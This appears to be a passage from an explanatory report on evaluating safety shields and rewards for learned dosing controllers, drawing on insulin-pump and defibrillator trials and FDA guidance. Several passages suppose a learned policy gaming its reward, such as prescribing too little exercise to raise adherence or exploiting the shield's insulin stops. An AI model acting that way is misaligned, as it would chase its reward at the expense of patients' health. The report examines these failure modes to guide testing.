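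The records also show what happened after the doses that patients actually received. Suppose an insulin shield would have blocked 50 of 1,000 recorded doses, and low glucose followed 20 of those 50 and 10 of the other 950. The shield would have flagged the doses before 20 of the 30 lows, which is some evidence that its forecasts work in real people. It might not have prevented all 20, since exercise may have caused some of them. Blocking the other 30 doses might still have been justified in some cases, because some patients may have avoided a low by eating when they felt their glucose dropping.

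Patient records can't show what would have happened if the patient had received the shield's replacement dose. For example, if the patient received 4 units of insulin and the shield would have cut the dose to 1, the records can't show how high glucose would have risen. Festor and colleagues did not assess the outcomes of safe and unsafe decisions, because estimating a policy's results from patients who weren't treated under it is too uncertain.

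The same gap affects the intervention rate for a new policy. The retrained AI Clinician made a hazardous recommendation at 1.9% of the points in the records, but clinicians had treated those patients up to each point. If the policy had chosen the earlier doses, they would have changed the patients' blood pressure and therefore its later recommendations, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Running the system in a hospital without showing anyone its recommendations would give counts for current patients, but clinicians would still be choosing every dose.

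## Trials in people, devices in use and what regulators ask for

Unlike records, a trial can show what happens when a shield changes a dose, because researchers decide which patients get the shield. Researchers have tested simple safety functions this way in hundreds of people, but two published trials of learned treatment each had only 16 patients and no comparison group.

### Stopping insulin at a threshold

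The simplest shield in an insulin pump stops delivery when the sensor reading falls to a set level. Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, tested one for three months in 247 people with type 1 diabetes. The pumps had no learned policy or reward, and patients managed their doses as usual. The researchers randomly assigned 121 people to a pump that could stop insulin for up to two hours and 126 to a similar pump without that function. Everyone had had at least two episodes of low blood sugar at night during a two-week run-in period, so there were lows for the function to prevent.

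The main measure of benefit combined how far glucose fell below 65 mg/dL at night with how long it stayed there. For example, 98 minutes at 55 mg/dL gives a score of 10 × 98 = 980. The average score per low was 980 with the function and 1,568 without it, a reduction of 37.5%. Lows were also less frequent with the function, at 1.5 a week instead of 2.2. The function helped most with the deepest lows, reducing the share of night-time readings below 50 mg/dL by 57% and the share between 60 and 70 mg/dL by 27%.

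A pump that stops insulin too readily could prevent low glucose but cause high glucose. To check for this, the researchers measured HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. The change in HbA1c differed between the groups by 0.05 percentage points, well within the limit of 0.4 set in advance. Average glucose did not improve, because the function could only withhold insulin, which does not lower high glucose.

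The average does not show that glucose rebounded after lows. Four hours after a night-time low began, mean glucose was 162 mg/dL with the function and 140 without it. The researchers also followed 1,438 nights on which the pump stopped for the full two hours. At the end of the stop, 33% of readings were still below 70, and two hours after delivery resumed, 26% were above 200. The researchers didn't know who had eaten, so food may explain some of the highs. The readings that stayed low are consistent with the review *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, which concluded that stopping insulin makes lows less severe but does not prevent them. By the time glucose reaches the threshold, the insulin that will push it lower may already be in the body.

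Four patients had a severe low, all in the comparison group. This is weak evidence that the function prevents severe lows, because there would be about a 7% chance of all four falling in that group even if the function made no difference. Two of the four events began in the evening, when using the function was optional. In a third, the sensor reading never fell below 76 mg/dL, so a pump set to stop at 70 would not have stopped.

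The sensors' average error was 13.6%, so a reading of 70 could easily mean a true level of 62 or 81. The researchers measured episodes of low glucose with the same sensors that the pump relied on. When a sensor read too high, the pump could fail to stop insulin and the researchers could fail to count the episode.

Some newer pumps stop insulin when they predict low glucose. *Intermittent Scanning Glucose Monitoring or Predicted Low Suspend Pump Treatment* describes a trial in which children used such a pump for one period and an ordinary pump for another. They spent 1.4% of the time below 54 mg/dL with the predictive pump and 2.3% with the ordinary one, a difference that chance could explain. In 19 of 51 observations, the child had no readings that low, so the shield had nothing to prevent. The two treatments also used different kinds of glucose monitoring, so the trial could not have isolated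 the shield's effect even if the difference had been clear.

### Defibrillators that act too readily

Needless interventions by an implanted defibrillator can do more harm than those by an insulin pump. The defibrillator monitors the heart's rhythm and delivers a shock or a burst of rapid pacing when it detects a dangerous rhythm. AbuBaha and colleagues describe a trial of 1,500 patients, MADIT-RIT, in which doctors programmed some devices to wait longer before acting or to respond only to faster heart rates. The share of patients who received inappropriate therapy fell from 20% to about 4%. The death rate with the higher heart-rate setting was less than half the rate with conventional programming.

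In a second trial, ADVANCE III, 1,902 patients had devices that required either 18 fast beats out of 24 or 30 out of 40 before acting. The longer requirement cut inappropriate shocks from 11.6 to 5.1 per 100 patient-years, with no increase in fainting or deaths.

Both trials changed the rule for intervening, then looked for both needless interventions and harm from waiting too long. Researchers could test an insulin shield the same way by giving everyone the same controller and randomly assigning thresholds of 70 or 80 mg/dL. Any difference in lows or highs between the groups would then come from the shield, not the reward.

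### Learned insulin doses in hospital

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, developed a dosing policy from hospital records and then tried it in patients. They used records of 12,981 people with type 2 diabetes to build a model that predicts how a patient's glucose will respond, and trained the policy on that model. The policy learned partly from a reward and partly by copying doctors' doses. The researchers included the copying to keep the policy's doses within a reasonable range, but, like a cost constraint, it can't stop a particular dose.

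Before the trial, the researchers checked the reward against a separate clinical measure, the share of glucose readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL. In the records, a higher estimated total reward went with a larger share of readings in that range, with a correlation of 0.80 in one set of patients and 0.73 in another. The final trial result alone would not have provided this comparison. Like the correlations described earlier, these may partly reflect how ill the patients were, and they may weaken once a policy is trained on the reward.

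The researchers next compared doses from the policy and from 15 doctors with reference doses that an expert panel had set for 40 patients. The policy's average error was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for those with four to seven years' experience and 0.95 for senior doctors. The panel also rated the effectiveness and safety of the dosing plans without knowing who had produced them. These results are useful evidence about the policy that doesn't depend on the reward. They are weaker evidence about whether the reward is sound, because a policy that copied doctors could agree well with the panel even if the reward added nothing.

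In the final trial, 16 patients received the system's doses. Their mean daily glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL, and none had a severe low or high glucose with ketosis, a dangerous build-up of acids. The trial had no comparison group, so it's unclear how much of the fall came from the policy and how much from hospital meals and closer attention. That no one had a severe low is weak evidence of safety, because a group of 16 would have none about 19% of the time even if each patient had a 10% chance of one.

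*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* describes a trial that randomly assigned people with type 2 diabetes to insulin dosing by AI-assisted software or by physicians. The groups were balanced by hospital and starting HbA1c, and patients were not told which kind of dosing they had. Such a trial can show whether a whole system treats people as well as doctors do. To test the reward separately, researchers would need another group whose software had the same safety limits but learned only by copying doctors.

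### An exercise programme that rewards adherence

Men often leak urine after surgeons remove the prostate, and exercises for the pelvic floor muscles can help. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, built an app that adjusts these exercises, drinking times and toilet schedules to each patient. Its reward credits doing the exercises, completing tasks and using the app, and penalises abrupt changes. The researchers left symptoms out of the reward because symptoms respond slowly and unevenly, and reserved them for judging the result.

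If researchers measure symptoms separately from the reward, they can compare the two to detect a faulty reward. A man is more likely to complete five minutes of exercise a day than thirty, so a policy rewarded for adherence could earn more reward by prescribing too little exercise to help. Adherence would then be high, but leakage would stay the same.

In the pilot, 16 men used the app for three months. The median number of leaks fell from seven a day to four, and the amount leaked in a one-hour test fell from 8.5 to 3.5 grams. But 11 of the men had undergone surgery within the previous three months, and leakage after this operation typically lasts 3 to 12 months. Many would have improved without the app, so the results could look good even if the reward was poor. Fan and colleagues found that changes in symptom scores tended to agree with changes in leakage. That supports the two clinical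 measures, but testing the reward would require comparing it with at least one of them.

The separation was also less complete than intended. In the paper's worked example, a fall in leakage reduces the penalty in the reward, so a symptom affects the reward. Fan and colleagues write that they deliberately did not give the reward a fully formal mathematical definition at this stage. Without a fixed formula, nobody can verify that the software calculates the intended reward, and another team can't train a second policy on it.

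The app has several shield-like features. It keeps changes within preset ranges, lets clinicians add limits for individual patients and sends uncertain recommendations to a clinician for review. These safeguards may have worked well, but because clinicians had to intervene in 3 of the 16 cases, the results reflect their decisions as well as the policy's.

### From silent running to automatic control

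Before a controller treats anyone, a hospital can run it silently. The controller receives live readings and calculates doses, but none of them reaches the patient. This tests whether the software handles missing data, late readings and patients unlike those in training. The team can also test the shield's forecasts by comparing the predicted effect of each dose a clinician gives with what happens to the patient. Testers can safely use live readings to construct harmful proposals, send them to the shield and see which it would permit.

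Silent running is a much weaker test of the policy, because the patient never receives the doses the policy proposes. Suppose glucose stays at 200 mg/dL for an hour and the policy proposes half a unit every five minutes. The proposals add up to 6 units, but the patient has received none of them. Under automatic control, the policy might have stopped after 2 units, once it took the earlier doses into account. If the software instead counts proposed insulin as delivered, the shield may start blocking doses because of insulin that isn't there. Either way, the totals and the intervention rate can be misleading.

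At the next stage, clinicians see the recommendations and decide whether to follow them. Their refusals are evidence about the reward as well as the shield. If they repeatedly reject doses that are safe in the short term but leave glucose too high, the reward probably gives too little weight to high glucose. A low refusal rate is harder to interpret, because clinicians who get used to a reliable system may stop checking it. The team can estimate this effect by inserting deliberately poor recommendations in a training simulator, where they can't reach a patient.

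Automatic control can then begin within narrow limits. For example, a hospital might let the policy change the usual insulin dose by no more than 10%. A policy trained on the insulin-saving reward could then do only limited damage, because it could cut doses by 10% but not let glucose drift to 240. Good results at this stage are mostly evidence that the limits work. If the hospital widens them to 50%, the reward has much more influence over treatment, so the earlier results no longer show that the patient is safe or well treated. Each time the limits widen, the team needs new evidence on how the shield behaves at the new limits and how the policy treats patients when the shield rarely intervenes.

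### US guidance on closed-loop devices

The main US guidance for these devices is the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). It covers machines that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically, including insulin systems, ventilators and devices that control anaesthesia or blood pressure. Its recommendations are not legally binding, and manufacturers may use other methods that comply with the law.

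The guidance does not mention rewards. The FDA states that the guidance is not meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and advises manufacturers to discuss their design and test plans with the agency. The FDA does ask them to describe the model, how they trained it, and how their data represent the intended patients. A thorough description of training would include the reward, but the guidance contains no request for evidence that the reward is right.

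| What the FDA recommends | What it tests in a learning controller |
|---|---|
| Limits on each dose, on how fast doses change and on the total given | The shield |
| Fallback modes for faults, with proof that users can respond | The shield and the people who take over |
| Targets for response time, overshoot and lasting error, with evidence that they suit patients | The whole device, including some effects of a bad reward |
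| Simulated worst cases, with varied patients and faulty parts | The whole device, or the shield if tested separately |
| Tests of how users respond to automation | The whole device in use |

The limits on total treatment should include what the device has delivered but the body hasn't yet responded to, which is the pending dose the shield had to track in the four-band example. As another example, the FDA says a device that mixes anaesthetic gases should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, the level in ordinary air.

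The guidance doesn't mention faulty rewards, but performance targets can catch some of them. If a controller should bring glucose to 120 mg/dL and keep it near that level, a policy that holds it at 240 fails, whatever reward it earned. A policy that causes harm without affecting any of the targets, such as one that keeps glucose steady through constant snacking, could still pass.

The FDA generally expects manufacturers to evaluate a controller on a different patient model from the one they used to design it. They should also compare the evaluation model's predictions with experimental or clinical data that they did not use to build it. This reduces the risk that the same simulator error affects both design and evaluation, provided the two models do not rest on the same assumptions.

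A device's fallback mode has to suit the patient. If a sensor disconnects, the FDA suggests that a drug pump could continue at a preset rate and notify the user of the reason for the change. The agency wants manufacturers to consider how long a person needs to react and whether they are trained to take over safely. With insulin, continuing at the last high rate could cause severely low glucose, while stopping for many hours could cause dangerously high glucose. A test would miss both problems if it checked only that the pump entered its fallback mode.

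Automation can also hide a patient's decline by treating its visible sign. Suppose a patient is bleeding and a controller keeps raising the dose of a drug that supports blood pressure. The pressure stays at 70 mmHg, above the shield's limit of 65, so the shield meets its requirement and no pressure alarm sounds. The rising dose is the clue that something else is wrong. The FDA warns that nurses or doctors who would have noticed a falling pressure may miss the problem. It recommends showing how much treatment the device is giving and has given, with alarms where necessary.

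Human-factors testing covers the people who must notice that clue. The FDA asks manufacturers to look for complacency, excessive trust in automation, loss of awareness and loss of skill. If the instructions depend on a user spotting a dangerous condition and stepping in, tests must show that users do so reliably enough. Some errors appear only in real use, so the agency suggests collecting data on users' responses to faults during clinical studies. It also suggests letting trainees experience failed alarms and other rare problems before they face them with a patient.

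### Binding rules for insulin controllers

Automated insulin controllers that connect to separate sensors and pumps must also meet special controls, which are legally binding requirements for that type of device. The consultancy Innolitics publishes them with a copy of the FDA's February 2026 clearance of two Medtronic insulin programs. The controls apply to the whole device and require manufacturers to supply clinical data that represent the intended patients and a study showing that people can use the controller safely. The FDA can also require manufacturers to collect data after release to find rare harms.

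Other requirements are more relevant to the shield. Manufacturers must document how they control each hazard, show that every control works in the final design, and explain how these controls affect the device's essential performance. For a learning controller, that explanation could include how often the shield blocks useful insulin. None of the special controls requires information about a reward or how a manufacturer trains an algorithm.

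Medtronic's two programs separate treatment from protection. SmartGuard adjusts background insulin every five minutes and can give correction doses, using what the clearance describes as adaptive control. Predictive Low Glucose Technology only stops and resumes insulin, based on the current glucose reading or a forecast 30 minutes ahead. Each stop lasts 30 minutes to two hours. The FDA gives the two functions different product codes, and Medtronic compared each with its own earlier version.

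But the stopping program works only in manual mode, when users set their own doses, so it is not a shield around SmartGuard. Bergenstal and colleagues tested a similar arrangement. Evidence that the program stops insulin safely in manual mode would not show how well it would handle doses from a learned policy. A policy might learn to rely on the stops, or propose a large dose just before one is due.

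For this clearance, Medtronic relied on clinical studies that the FDA had already reviewed and on simulated patients that it had compared with real patients from such studies. Relying on this evidence is reasonable when the algorithm hasn't changed. But a newly trained policy could put the simulated patients in conditions that were rare in those studies, where they may not match real people well.

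The special controls also require a record of the controller's commands, the pump's confirmations, faults, alarms and lost connections. This minimum list does not include doses that a policy proposed and a shield changed before any command went out. The FDA's broader guidance recommends recording whatever is essential for finding the cause of a failure. For a learning controller, that should include both the proposed and the delivered dose.

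### Changing the software after clearance

A manufacturer can use a predetermined change control plan to ask the FDA to approve certain future changes in advance. Changes that follow the plan don't need a new application. If the manufacturer departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it has to apply again. Medtronic's 2026 plan covers connecting the programs to more devices. It describes the changes, how the company will test them and what effects they could have.

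According to AbuBaha and colleagues, most cleared AI tools do narrow tasks, and the approval routes for those tools don't yet cover closed-loop systems that adapt. A plan that allowed retraining would need to limit more than the change in average time in range, because an updated policy could improve that average by two percentage points while causing more severe lows in children or relying on the shield three times as often.

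The plan would also have to list the earlier tests that the manufacturer repeats after each kind of change. Even an update that only adds training data requires repeating some of them, because the new policy may propose doses that the old one never did.
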